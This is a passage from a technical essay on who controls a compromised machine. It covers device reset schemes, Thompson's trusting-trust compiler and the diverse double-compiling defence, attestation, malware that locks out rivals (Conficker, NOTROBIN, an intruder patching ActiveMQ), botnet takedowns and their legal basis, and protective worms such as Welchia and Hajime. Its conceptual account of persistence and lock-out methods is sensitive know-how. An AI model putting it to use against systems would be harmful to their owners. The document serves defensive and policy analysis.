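Stajano and Anderson consider several ways to reset a device. A hospital thermometer could reset whenever someone returns it to the bowl of disinfectant, ready for the next doctor. Other devices could reset after a fixed time. A device that people are likely to steal should reset only on its owner's order. The maker could also keep a master password that resets the device, in case the owner loses the key.

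Suppose a criminal has imprinted a router, but its maker has the master password. The criminal can use the router for now, but the maker can later reset it and give it a new key, which the criminal cannot do in return. The right to reset therefore gives more lasting control than the current key, provided that whoever resets the router imprints it again before a rival does. Stajano and Anderson avoid this race by having the owner transfer the key through an electrical contact, so that only someone touching the device can imprint it.

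An owner can also accidentally give away the right to reset a device. In Stajano's *The Resurrecting Duckling - what next?*, the owner can load a policy that states who else may do what with the device. If the policy allows a friend to replace it, the friend can write a new one that permits a reset, then reset the device and lock out the original owner. Similarly, if a router's update program can rewrite all the router's software, anyone who can send it updates can change the rule about who may send them.

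If only the owner can reset a device, and the owner loses the key and has no backup, nobody can use the device again. A master password solves that problem but permanently gives the maker more control over the device than the owner has.

The duckling rule applies only to a device that implements it correctly. If the router's settings page has an exploitable flaw, any stranger who can reach the page can in effect order a reset. Someone could also open the case and tamper with the hardware. By Stajano's standard, tampering should cost more than buying a device that is still imprintable. That is enough to discourage a thief who wants a free router, but not a spy who wants the router in a particular house.

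### Compilers that pass on hidden code

A party that takes over a machine also has to know that none of the previous party's software remains. Even software it compiles from clean source code may be compromised, as Thompson (1984) showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson started with a C compiler that was itself written in C, so that each version compiled the next. His first change made the compiler add a secret password, which he knew, whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords at login. His second change made it add both changes whenever it compiled a new version of the compiler. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source code. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler got another altered compiler, and nobody could find the changes by reading the source.

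The installed compiler determined what its successor would contain. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, or in the processor's microcode, and would be harder to detect at lower levels of the system.

In 1998 Henry Spencer posted a brief description of a way to detect such hidden code. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed the idea in detail and formally proved that it works under certain assumptions. The method needs a second compiler from a different origin. This compiler may be slow and may even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect the test. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the steps are as follows.

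1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result contains different machine code from the suspect, because the second compiler translates differently, but it should behave exactly as the source specifies.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new program with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden changes, it also behaves exactly as its source specifies. The two compilers then produce identical output from the same source, so the program from step 2 should match the suspect exactly. Otherwise, the two will differ.

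The compiler must always give the same output for the same input, and the tester must trust the computer and the comparison program. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small one that somebody had deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source. People still have to check the source for malicious code, but that is far easier than checking machine code.

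A proof about the finished machine code would also expose a hidden password, provided the specification rules one out.

### Signed reports from the machine

A provider with a million routers cannot examine each one by hand. *Remote attestation* lets a machine send a signed report of the software it has loaded. *On the effectiveness of virtualization-based security* (2014) describes a separate chip that records a hash of each piece of software from the moment the power comes on. Cryptography prevents malware from misreporting the record. An outsider can then compare the hashes with those of known good versions, as the Android Open Source Project suggests for phones.

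The chip can also start a new record for a single module while the system is running, and the module then runs without letting any existing malware execute. But an attacker may still exploit a bug in the module by giving it unexpected inputs. The record shows which software the machine loaded, so it stays the same if an attacker later takes over that software.

Attestation also depends on a secret key inside the machine. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, point out that attestation can't help once an attacker has copied all the machine's secrets, because the attacker can then give every answer a clean machine would give. The owner has no cryptographic way to tell whether the attacker is still there. Organisations that face skilled attackers may end up replacing the hardware.

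### Testing a machine that may hold malware

*Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) proposes a test that needs no secrets and no special chip. In its example, a user wants to start a formally verified kernel on a machine that may already be infected. The user connects a small trusted device, the *verifier*, directly to the machine. The verifier sends the machine a command to fill its entire memory with content the user has chosen. It then sends random numbers that define a calculation on all of that content, and checks both the answer and how long the machine took.

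A miniature version has three memory cells, which should contain 5, 7 and 2. The verifier sends a random number *x*, such as 10. The machine must calculate 5 + 7*x* + 2*x*², divide by 101 and send back the remainder. The sum is 275, so the right answer is 73. If malware has overwritten the 7 with an 8, the machine gets 83 instead. Whatever wrong values malware puts in the cells, at most two of the 101 possible values of *x* will still give the right answer, and the malware has to fill the cells before it receives *x*.

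The real calculation has the same form but covers every word of memory, *v*₀ to *v*_d. It adds up the terms (*v*ᵢ ⊕ *s*ᵢ) × *x*ⁱ and takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime *p*. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. The machine calculates each *s*ᵢ from *k* more random numbers. These fill all the processor's general-purpose registers, the small stores it calculates with, so malware cannot hide there either.

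Malware could keep a copy of the correct content elsewhere and calculate the answer from that, but this takes extra instructions. Gligor and Woo proved that in their model of a computer the honest program needs *k* + 22 words of space and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* steps. With 16 registers and a million words of memory, the calculation takes about 552 million steps. An attacker who uses less space or time can get the right answer only by luck, with a probability of at most 3/*p*. Malware that does the full calculation therefore has no space or time left for anything else.

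For a machine with *c* processors and controllers, the chance that malware survives one test is at most 9*c*/*p*. With 16 of them and 32-bit words, this limit is about one in 15 million. Running the test twice lowers the limit to about one in 220 trillion.

The timing must be exact. Earlier tests of this kind allowed slack of 0.2 to 2.6 percent, which an attacker could use to hide changes. Malware might also gain time by loading data into the processor's cache before the test, so the machine has to clear or disable its caches first. On a small computer board with 512 megabytes of memory, the calculation took close to 700 seconds with 64 random numbers.

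The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier is trustworthy and has a source of true random numbers.
- The user has correct specifications for the processor and every controller chip, and the hardware matches them.
- The verifier tests all these chips at the same time. Otherwise one chip could help another with its calculation, or reinfect a chip that had already passed.
- The connection is fast and regular enough to reveal whether the machine is getting help from another computer.

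None of these assumptions limits the attacker's computing power. Gligor and Woo allow for an attacker who can break all ordinary cryptography but cannot predict the random numbers.

The test can detect malware but cannot remove it. Malware that controls the boot loader can block the user's content from loading, and the machine then fails the test. The user knows that something is wrong but still needs another way to install clean software. A machine that passes contains only what the user chose, though the test does not check that software for flaws.

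Doku and Dinda built the first working version, on an ordinary board with an ARM processor. Their prototype checks the processor's 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory 500 times in about ten seconds. Malware has to move out to slower memory and back on every pass, and the delays add up. The prototype could detect single-instruction malware, with almost no missed infections and few false alarms.

Real hardware made the timing difficult. An overheating processor slows itself down, which can add tens of milliseconds. Doku and Dinda had to fix the clock speed, turn off other devices on the board and measure normal timings beforehand on a machine they trusted. They also assumed that the attacker had not changed the hardware, and that any chip able to write directly to memory was either trustworthy or switched off. A provider could meet these conditions in a workshop, but not for a router in someone's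 home reached over the internet.

### A router with four installers

The router from the earlier example shows how these mechanisms work together. Suppose it is a cheap model. One storage chip holds the boot loader, the maker's public key and the main system, and the running system can rewrite all of it. The reset button only sends a signal to the installed software. The maker's update program checks signatures correctly, but the settings page has the familiar flaw.

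The maker controls the router when it leaves the factory. Anyone who can reach the settings page can take over the router, because the flaw lets them run commands without going through the update program.

A worm arrives first and stays in working memory, writing nothing to the storage chip. While it runs, it can block the maker's updates, but the household can remove it by unplugging the router. When the router restarts, the boot loader loads the factory system, which still has the flaw, so the worm may return within minutes. To keep it out, someone has to disconnect the router from the internet, restart it and install a repaired system before reconnecting it. A rival can also remove the worm by using the same flaw, unless the worm has closed it.

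Next, a careful criminal gets in through the settings page and stops the worm. The criminal writes a system with no exploitable flaws to the storage chip, and replaces the boot loader and the maker's public key. Unplugging the router now only restarts the criminal's system. Nobody can remove that system over the internet, because the maker's updates have the wrong signature and the settings page no longer has the flaw that let the worm in. The criminal's software also controls the reset button, so pressing it may bring up a convincing set-up page and change nothing.

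The household eventually returns the router to the provider, which owns it. A technician switches it off, connects directly to the storage chip and writes a repaired system, a new boot loader and the provider's own key. The criminal's software cannot prevent this because it is not running. The router's wireless chip has its own firmware, which the technician also has to check or replace.

| Party in control | What survives a power cut | Who can evict it |
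|---|---|---|
| Maker, with the flawed factory system | The system and the maker's key | Anyone who can reach the settings page |
| Worm in working memory | Nothing | Anyone who unplugs the router, or a rival using the same flaw |
| Careful criminal | The criminal's system, boot loader and key | Someone who can write directly to the storage chip |
| Provider, after the repair | The repaired system and the provider's key | Someone else with physical access, or anyone who finds a remaining flaw |

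If the maker had fixed its public key and first start-up code in hardware, the criminal could still take over the running system, but the altered boot loader would fail its check at the next start. The criminal would then lose control, though the router might not work until someone repaired it.

Hardware can also help the criminal. Some chips have memory that anyone can write once and nobody can change afterwards. If the maker left the space for a key empty and the criminal wrote one there first, the technician could still rewrite the storage chip, but the processor would not run the new software. The provider would have to replace the processor, and if the router was cheap, throwing it away would make more sense. The maker can prevent this by writing its own key before the router leaves the factory.

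### Who can usually reinstall anyway

Three parties can often install new software regardless of what the current software allows. Someone who physically holds a machine can cut its power, write to its storage or replace its parts, but a key fixed in hardware limits what they can install. If a locked phone accepts only software signed with the maker's key, its buyer can switch it off or destroy it but cannot simply install another operating system.

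The maker of that phone can sign software that passes all its checks, but still has to deliver it. An attacker who controls the running system can block the download, and the maker may then need the holder to restart the phone or connect it to a computer. A thief who copies the maker's signing key can sign software for every device that trusts it. Replacing the key is especially hard if the maker has fixed it in hardware.

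In a cloud data centre, the host has physical possession of the machine and also controls the layer beneath the customer's software. The customer rents a virtual machine, which runs on top of the host's monitor, the layer where SubVirt put the malware. The customer can install a verified kernel that keeps out strangers and the host's other customers, but the host can normally still read the virtual machine's memory, change its disk or replace its software. Some processors can run programs in a protected area that even the operating system cannot read, which limits how far the host can spy on the customer. The host can still delete the virtual machine and start another in its place.

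## Malware that locks out rivals, and how authorities have removed it

Real criminals, like the careful but imaginary one in the router example, have tried to lock rivals out of machines they had broken into. None of them is known to have used verified software, and each blocked some ways in but left others open. Police and intelligence services have since taken many infected machines away from the people who controlled them, and how they got in shows where an incumbent's control is weakest.

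### Conficker

Conficker is a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft announced a patch on 23 October 2008, according to Aben's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (2009). The worm appeared four weeks later and infected millions of computers.

In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) studied Conficker with *honeypots*, computers that researchers leave exposed so that malware will attack them. They found Conficker on nearly all their honeypots running Windows 2000 or XP, and wrote that it had "relentlessly pushed all other infection agents out of the way".

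Their follow-up, *Conficker C Analysis* (2009), explains how the worm kept rivals out. Conficker patched the faulty Windows routine in memory so that other malware could no longer use the flaw. A restart removed the patch, but the worm started with Windows and reapplied it. Other computers infected with Conficker could still get in through the flaw, and one version of the worm used this route to deliver updates.

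A rival might have exploited that exception by imitating an infected computer. To prevent this, Conficker ran an update only if it carried the malware authors' digital signature, however it arrived. Porras and colleagues judged the scheme "generally robust to direct attack".

Conficker's code for checking signatures had a flaw. It used MD6, a hash function that Ron Rivest's group at MIT had published weeks earlier. The group's program for MD6 contained a buffer overflow, which Conficker's developers copied. If the flaw had been exploitable, a rival could have used it to take over the botnet, but Porras and colleagues found that nobody could use it to take over an infected computer. Conficker's developers repaired it anyway, about two weeks after it became widely known, with the same fix as Rivest's group.

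Conficker also shut out Microsoft and the computer's owner. It turned off automatic Windows updates, deleted the saved copies of the system that an owner could have restored, and blocked connections to web addresses containing words such as "microsoft" or "virus". Every second, it looked for 23 kinds of program that might detect or remove it, and shut down any it found. But it controlled nothing beneath Windows, so an owner could still erase the disk and install a clean system.

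The malware's authors also needed to reach infected computers without being blocked, so each computer generated a daily list of web addresses and looked there for updates. The early versions generated 250 addresses a day, and a group of companies and researchers stopped anyone from registering them. The third version, in March 2009, generated 50,000 a day, of which each computer tried 500 at random. Defenders had to block all 50,000 every day, but if the malware's authors registered 100 of them, each computer had about a 63 percent chance of trying at least one. Defenders could register addresses too, but without the signing key they could only count the computers that connected.

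The worm lasted for more than a decade. The encyclopedia article *Conficker worm* lists about 1.7 million infected computers in 2010 and 2011, about 400,000 in 2015 and an estimated 500,000 in 2019. The figures are rough, and the apparent rise after 2015 may only reflect a different way of counting.

### Intruders who close the hole behind them

The malware Adylkuzz was already using a flaw in Windows file sharing when WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom, began spreading through the same flaw on 12 May 2017. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* reports that Adylkuzz was using it by 2 May, and possibly by 24 April. Adylkuzz left the flaw in place but blocked incoming connections to file sharing, which WannaCry needed.

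Proofpoint thought this might have limited WannaCry's spread, but nobody measured the effect. When Proofpoint's researchers put a vulnerable computer online to catch WannaCry, Adylkuzz infected it within 20 minutes, and the same thing happened each time they repeated the test.

Adylkuzz used the computers to earn a cryptocurrency called Monero, and three of its payment addresses had received about $43,000 in total. It fetched its instructions over outgoing connections, so blocking file sharing didn't cut it off. The block did stop people from opening shared files, and several large organisations noticed network problems, which they at first blamed on WannaCry. Proofpoint wrote its account while the attack was still under way, so it covers only about the first three weeks.

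In January 2020, several groups of attackers were exploiting a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a device that manages traffic into company networks. Ballenthin and Madeley, of the security company FireEye, found that one intruder deleted other criminals' malware and then installed a program to keep them out (*Vigilante Deploying Mitigation for Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability While Maintaining Backdoor*, 2020). The researchers named the program NOTROBIN.

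The usual attack sent one request to place a file of commands on the device and a second to run it. NOTROBIN checked the relevant folder eight times a second and deleted suspicious files before the attacker could run them. It did not delete files with a secret key in their names, so NOTROBIN's operator could still get in. Ballenthin and Madeley recovered nearly 100 different keys and never saw the same copy of NOTROBIN at two clients, so a rival who learned one client's key could not use it elsewhere.

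On one device the researchers examined, several attackers had got in before NOTROBIN was installed. It then blocked more than a dozen attempts in three days. Because the flaw was still there, this protection depended on NOTROBIN detecting each dangerous file and deleting it in time. The researchers had not seen the intruder who installed NOTROBIN come back, and suspected that they were collecting devices for a later campaign.

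An intruder that the security company Red Canary detected in 2025 went further and installed the official patch. *Patching for persistence*, by Johns, Brook and Edmonds, describes attacks on cloud servers through a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. The intruder first set up other ways to get back in, then downloaded two repaired files from the software's public repository and replaced the faulty files with them.

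The patch closed the hole to everybody, including the intruder, and a restart would not reopen it. But the intruder also weakened the server in other ways. In one case, the intruder changed its settings to let the most powerful account log in remotely, which most modern Linux systems forbid by default. The patch locked out rivals who relied on the ActiveMQ flaw, but not those who might steal or guess a password.

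Johns and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted to avoid notice. A scan for known flaws would show the server as repaired, and no clumsy rival would break in and alert the owner. A practitioner quoted in Security Magazine notes that patch-management systems usually don't record who applied a patch. Johns and colleagues therefore advise administrators to check who installed a patch as well as whether it is present.

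### Why more intruders don't do this

Ballenthin and Madeley examined dozens of successful attacks on Citrix devices by several groups, and only one group stood out for blocking the others. This is surprising if a lock-out is so useful, since most intruders would then be expected to attempt one.

One reason is that many intruders don't enter through a software flaw. Criminals spread the malware Emotet and Qakbot mainly through email attachments and links, and those behind Gootloader broke into websites with stolen passwords. An intruder could not have closed these routes by installing a patch.

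Some criminals also lose very little by sharing a machine. Two thieves can copy the same password without interfering with each other, but two programs that mine cryptocurrency have to divide the processor. This may be why Adylkuzz blocked its rivals and why the Citrix intruder removed mining programs. Those programs also use nearly all of a processor's capacity, which can alert the owner.

Vulnerable machines have also been plentiful, as Murphy and Stone argued, so a criminal who loses one can usually find another. Locking out rivals takes work and may break something the owner uses, as when Adylkuzz broke file sharing.

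The practice may also be more common than reported, since a server that an intruder has patched looks like one that its owner maintains well. Johns and colleagues note that intruders have patched other flaws in the same way.

### How police took over Emotet and Qakbot

Emotet's operators used their botnet to deliver other malware, including ransomware. Each infected computer tried to contact the operators' servers about every 15 minutes through a chain of relays. In January 2021, police outside the United States gained access to some of those servers in their own countries. The US Department of Justice's *In the Matter of the Search of Computers Infected with Emotet Malware* (2021), an application for a search warrant, describes what they did next.

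The police replaced a file on one server with their own, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine Emotet update. The new file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with police servers, so the operators could no longer communicate with those computers.

The method reached only computers that were switched on and contacted the right server. About 2,000 computers in the United States received the file in the first three and a half weeks, although the police had identified more than 45,000 there that seemed to be infected. The FBI asked for another two weeks to reach more of them.

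In 2023 the FBI took over Qakbot, a botnet of about 700,000 computers whose administrators sold access to ransomware gangs. Agents had gained access to computers the administrators used and knew the keys that protected the botnet's messages. The US Department of Justice's warrant application (2023) describes the plan.

1. Some infected computers served as relays. The FBI would use Qakbot's own commands and keys to make each relay install an FBI module with a new key, which would cut off the administrators.
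2. The FBI would then tell the relays to pass messages to an FBI server instead of the administrators' servers.
3. Other infected computers checked in every one to four minutes. When they did, the FBI server would tell them to download a program that disconnected them from Qakbot.

The order matters because the administrators could otherwise have told the relays to ignore the FBI. Qakbot's encryption did not protect the administrators once the FBI knew their keys. The internet provider in the router example would face the same danger if someone stole its signing key.

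The police files did not remove other malware that Emotet or Qakbot had already installed, such as programs that steal bank passwords, so a computer that received one of these files might still have been infected.

### Sality's unguarded list

Sality first appeared in 2003 and had infected more than 11 million devices by the time it was removed 23 years later, according to Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. It had no central server that the police could seize, because infected computers passed instructions directly to one another. The computers checked a digital signature on each program the operator sent, so outsiders could not simply send their own.

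CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company and its partners disrupted the Sality network on 31 August 2026 without using the operator's signing keys. Each infected computer kept a list of others it could contact and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Sality had no way to verify the identity of these computers, so any computer on the internet could join the list by responding correctly to Sality's messages.

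CrowdStrike made infected computers replace the genuine entries in their lists with entries for its own computers. It could not contact the many infected machines behind firewalls, so it waited for them to contact one of its computers during a routine check. The operator's signatures were still valid, but more than 15,000 infected machines no longer received anything the operator had signed.

The operator could not repair this weakness. Sality spread by attaching itself to programs on disks and shared drives, so a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. CrowdStrike concludes that every weakness in Sality's messages was permanent. Conficker's authors, by contrast, could respond to the defenders within weeks because they had a working way to update the worm.

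The operation isolated the computers but did not clean them. The programs that Sality had installed, including one that redirected cryptocurrency payments to the operator, continued to run. CrowdStrike estimated that the operator had stolen about $150,000 this way. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* adds that the Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, was working with internet providers to find and notify the victims.

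Police and researchers had used altered lists before, against the botnets GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017. A takeover does not stop the operators from starting again. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* recounts that researchers neutralised the Waledac botnet in September 2010, and that the first version of Kelihos appeared three months later. Each takeover of Kelihos led to a sturdier version, until the fifth and last.

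### Set-top boxes and websites

The intruder behind the XCPE botnet was allegedly the machines' own manufacturer. *Google Dismantles XCPE Botnet Enrolled in 1.3 Million Boxes* (Hunt, 2026) reports Google's claim that Videostrong, a maker of television set-top boxes, built a backdoor into many models and sold access to criminals. The boxes passed Google's tests because they loaded the malicious code only after a customer first switched them on.

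Buyers normally rely on the manufacturer to repair a device, but they could not do so here. Instead, around the end of October 2026, Google and its partners disrupted the botnet by taking legal action against the domains and servers that controlled it. Google also stopped Videostrong from making devices with Google's apps preinstalled. Hunt does not report that anyone removed the backdoor from the boxes. If it is still there, someone who gained control of a server that the boxes trust might be able to use them again.

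Two weeks later, the US Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that investigators had removed the malware Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized the domain names that criminals used to control it. Courts had authorised the operation. The announcement does not explain how investigators got into the servers.

Gootloader's administrator had used stolen passwords to break into sites built with WordPress, a popular program for publishing websites. A stolen password can still work after the malware is removed from the server. The FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) reports more than 1,000 infected sites as of October.

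Police had faced the same problem in June, when they cleaned 14,971 WordPress sites of the malware SocGholish. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Dutch police removed the backdoors, but the owners had to change their own passwords and delete any administrator accounts they didn't recognise. The FBI counted 1,509 SocGholish sites still active between April and July.

### Whether anyone broke a sound lock

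| Operation | What gave the authorities or companies a way in | The original route of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | Access to the operators' servers | Email, still open |
| Qakbot, 2023 | The administrators' computers and keys | Email, still open |
| Sality, 2026 | A list of peers that anyone could join | Infected files, still open |
| XCPE, 2026 | Legal action against domains and servers | A factory backdoor that nobody is reported to have removed |
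| Gootloader, 2026 | Court orders, with the technical method unpublished | Stolen passwords, for owners to change |

In these cases, the authorities obtained the operators' servers or keys, used an unprotected part of the malware, or cut the machines off from outside. The published accounts do not describe anyone forging a signature or breaking a cipher.

A spying program called Snake comes closer to being an exception. According to a warrant application from the US Department of Justice, FBI agents examined infected computers with their owners' consent and learned how to send Snake commands. They then asked a judge for permission to use those commands to disable it permanently on other computers. If Snake had accepted only properly signed commands, the FBI would have needed a signing key that the infected computers did not contain. Unless the FBI got that key elsewhere, Snake's protection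 against outsiders' commands was flawed.

None of these operations broke a lock, which is weak evidence that a sound lock is hard to break. Governments announce their successes and probably choose targets they can find a way into. They also had no reason to attack a signature when a server was easier to reach. The long lives of Conficker and Sality are better evidence, because many capable people wanted to stop them.

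None of the incumbents met the argument's conditions either, since each left somebody a way in. But the cases show that an incumbent can lose its machines without anyone defeating its best protection. To keep them, it has to secure its updates, its keys, its servers and every message its software acts on.

The original route of infection usually stayed open. None of the accounts of the five operations in the table describes the authorities closing it. In December 2023 the FBI used a botnet's own command channel to delete malware from hundreds of old routers, which the Chinese-linked group Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its activity. Weeks later it cleaned a network of routers that Russian military intelligence had been using. According to The Hacker News (2026), both operations left the weaknesses in place, and a restart or factory reset could undo the FBI's protection against reinfection.

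The intruder in Red Canary's case thus repaired the servers more thoroughly than the police did in any of these operations. The police had legal reasons for doing less.

### The law on remote removal

Changing software on someone else's computer without permission is usually a crime, even for police officers, unless the law authorises them to do it. In the United States, the FBI relies on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. After defendants challenged a judge's power to approve remote searches of computers far outside the judge's district, the Justice Department lobbied to change the rule, and the change took effect in 2016, according to Criminal Legal News.

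The part that matters for botnets is Rule 41(b)(6)(B), which the Emotet application quotes. A judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can authorise a remote search of computers elsewhere if three conditions hold:

- The investigation concerns intentional damage to computers, or a related offence under the same part of the computer-crime law.
- Someone has damaged the computers without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment of a program or data, so malware is enough.
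- The computers are in five or more judicial districts.

A large botnet easily meets these conditions. The FBI must also show *probable cause*, meaning good reason to believe the search will find evidence or tools of a crime. A single warrant can then cover every infected computer in the country.

The rule allows agents to search computers and to seize or copy information, but doesn't mention replacing software. The Emotet and Qakbot warrant applications therefore described the malware's encryption keys and server lists as the things to seize. The police overwrote them, which also disconnected the computers from the malware's servers. In both applications, the FBI promised not to alter the owner's operating system, files or programs except as described there. Such a warrant lets the FBI change the criminals' software but gives it no general permission to repair the owner's.

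The US Department of Justice has asked to do slightly more in other cases. In an application to remove malware from infected routers, it proposed "limited, reversible steps to prevent re-infection". Owners kept the final say over their routers because the steps were reversible, but anyone who reset a router could also undo the protection and expose it again.

Critics object that the owners never agreed. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) criticised a judge for letting the FBI install software on people's computers, and questioned how the FBI could tell which ones were infected. The Qakbot application answers the second point well. Only an infected computer had the addresses and keys needed to communicate with the botnet's servers, so a clean computer would not have contacted them.

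A Techdirt reader answered the main objection by saying that the FBI had used only access the criminals already had, and gave up that access by removing the malware. The FBI could not have asked 200,000 American owners for permission without warning Qakbot's administrators. For the same reason, it asked to wait until 30 days after the operation to tell the owners.

This is a reasonable case for acting first, but it leaves the owner relying on the FBI's assurance that its software is harmless. The application states that agents tested the files extensively and checked the source code, but it doesn't mention any outside testing. An error in a file meant for 700,000 computers could do a lot of harm, and an owner whose computer stopped working during those 30 days might not know whom to ask.

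Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, has since done something similar under a different law. In May 2024 a judge issued a warrant allowing it to enter infected servers, home routers, doorbells and other devices in Canada, destroy the data of two foreign-run botnets and disconnect the devices from them. The Hacker News reports that this would probably have been a crime without the warrant. The court stressed that CSIS was acting against devices and not trying to identify their users. The court released a public version of its reasons only in June 2026, and it is still unclear whether anyone told the devices' owners.

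## Worms that patch the machines they enter

The file police used to disconnect computers from Emotet reached only a small share of them in its first few weeks. A worm can enter many thousands of machines in an hour and patch the vulnerability it used to enter, which the police operations usually left open. A *protective worm*, also called a white or benevolent worm, spreads like a malicious one but removes malware from the machines it enters, patches them, or both. If such worms worked well, defenders could regain control of machines as fast as criminals infect them.

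The idea of a worm that repairs the machines it enters is almost as old as computer networks. In the early 1970s a program called Reaper moved across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, deleting copies of Creeper, an experimental program that spread the same way. In 1998 the American hacker Max Butler wrote a program that repaired a flaw in BIND, software that translates internet names into addresses, on US military computers. The program also left him a hidden way back in. *Up With Good Worms* (Rapoza, 2003) describes the Cheese worm of 2001, which entered Linux machines that had a known flaw and then patched them.

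### Welchia

In August 2003 the worm Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in July. Nineteen research universities later reported spending an average of about $300,000 each, over five weeks, to recover from Blaster and its variants.

While Blaster was still spreading, somebody released Welchia, also called Nachi. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) described it as apparently a "misguided attempt to do good". Welchia entered Windows XP machines through the same flaw as Blaster, and some Windows 2000 machines through an older one. Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* reports that the worm deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and then restarted the machine.

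The worst damage came from Welchia's search for more machines. Weaver and Ellis (2006) report in *White Worms Don't Work* that Blaster searched slowly, but a fault in Welchia's search program flooded local networks with traffic. The security company Symantec reported severe disruption inside large companies, which kept some staff from reaching essential systems and administrators from removing Blaster.

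Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services nearly stopped on 50,000 computers in a network shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps. In a message to a security mailing list, Weaver (2003) cited a report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and called this "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The Navy had spent a month testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it when Welchia arrived.

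Welchia's author had skipped that kind of testing. In *Return of the Anti-Zombies*, Seltzer (2005) notes that the first version did not check whether a Windows 2000 machine had the earlier update that the patch required. This and other mistakes caused problems on many machines. Seltzer adds that Microsoft's patches were large for the time, so many computers trying to download the same file at once could use up a company's whole internet connection.

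Welchia may not have been meant to protect machines. Weaver and Ellis point out that it opened a backdoor on each one, and they think its author patched machines only to keep rivals out and to remove a worm that was crashing the machines. If so, the author was doing what the Citrix intruder did in 2020. A machine's owner could not easily have inferred the motive from the patch, which would have been the same either way.

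### Hajime and Mirai

Mirai appeared in 2016. It infected cheap internet-connected devices, mainly cameras and digital video recorders, and used them to overwhelm websites with traffic. Somebody published its source code at the end of that September, and other criminals built their own versions. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that infections later peaked at 600,000. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) describes the versions as playing "king of the hill" for the same devices.

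*Hey, you, keep away from my device* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2017) explains how Mirai kept control of a device after infecting it. Mirai shut down any other malware it recognised and closed the network services through which a rival might enter. Many of these devices cannot save changes to their built-in software, so Mirai existed only in working memory and a restart erased it. Mirai therefore disabled a timer that restarts the device if it freezes. If the device did restart, any worm that found it could infect it again.

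Researchers discovered the Hajime worm in October 2016. It entered the same kinds of devices as Mirai and closed four of the services that other worms used. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) reports that Hajime had a program for spreading but none for attacking. About every ten minutes, it displayed a message from its author that began "Just a white hat, securing some systems."

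Hajime accepted only messages with its author's digital signature, so Symantec had little doubt that the author had written this one, but it was less sure that the author was telling the truth. The author kept a backdoor into every infected device and could have added an attack program at any time.

Hajime's protection also existed only in memory, so a restart erased it. Mirai might control a device one day, Hajime after the next restart, and some other worm after that. Symantec concluded that only new firmware would end this cycle. Firmware is different for each device, and on some devices nobody can replace it without physical access.

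Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked the Hajime worm for four months in 2018 (*Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, 2019). At first it had about 40,000 active devices at any time. The number reached 95,746 in May, 31 hours after the worm's author added a new way to break into devices. But the infected devices kept changing, because the median infection lasted only about five hours.

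Restarts probably explain part of this turnover, but Herwig and colleagues could not confirm this. They cite an earlier study in which home routers restarted about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones. If restarts were the main cause, infections should have lasted longest in developed countries, yet they were generally shorter in the United States than in Brazil or India.

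On 26 March 2018, Hajime's author updated the worm to survive restarts on one type of processor, used in about three quarters of the infected devices. The median infection then lasted 6.9 hours, up from 5.6. The update may not be the reason, because the author had started infecting a new group of devices two days earlier.

Hajime did not drive the other worms out. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* found that no single botnet dominated IoT devices any longer and that two of Mirai's major descendants had infected mostly different addresses.

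### Two worms at the same speed

A simple model shows when a protective worm can catch up. It extends the standard epidemic equation, in which the rate of new infections is proportional to the number of infected machines multiplied by the number that can still be infected. *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) applies this equation to a single worm.

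Suppose the malicious worm has *I* machines, the protective worm has *P*, and *S* machines are still open. Both worms search equally fast, and *b* stands for that speed. If both close the hole behind them, neither can take a machine from the other, so they compete only for the open ones:

d*I*/d*t* = *bSI*

d*P*/d*t* = *bSP*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which *I* and *P* grow. At any moment both worms grow by the same percentage, which falls as open machines run out, so the ratio of *P* to *I* never changes.

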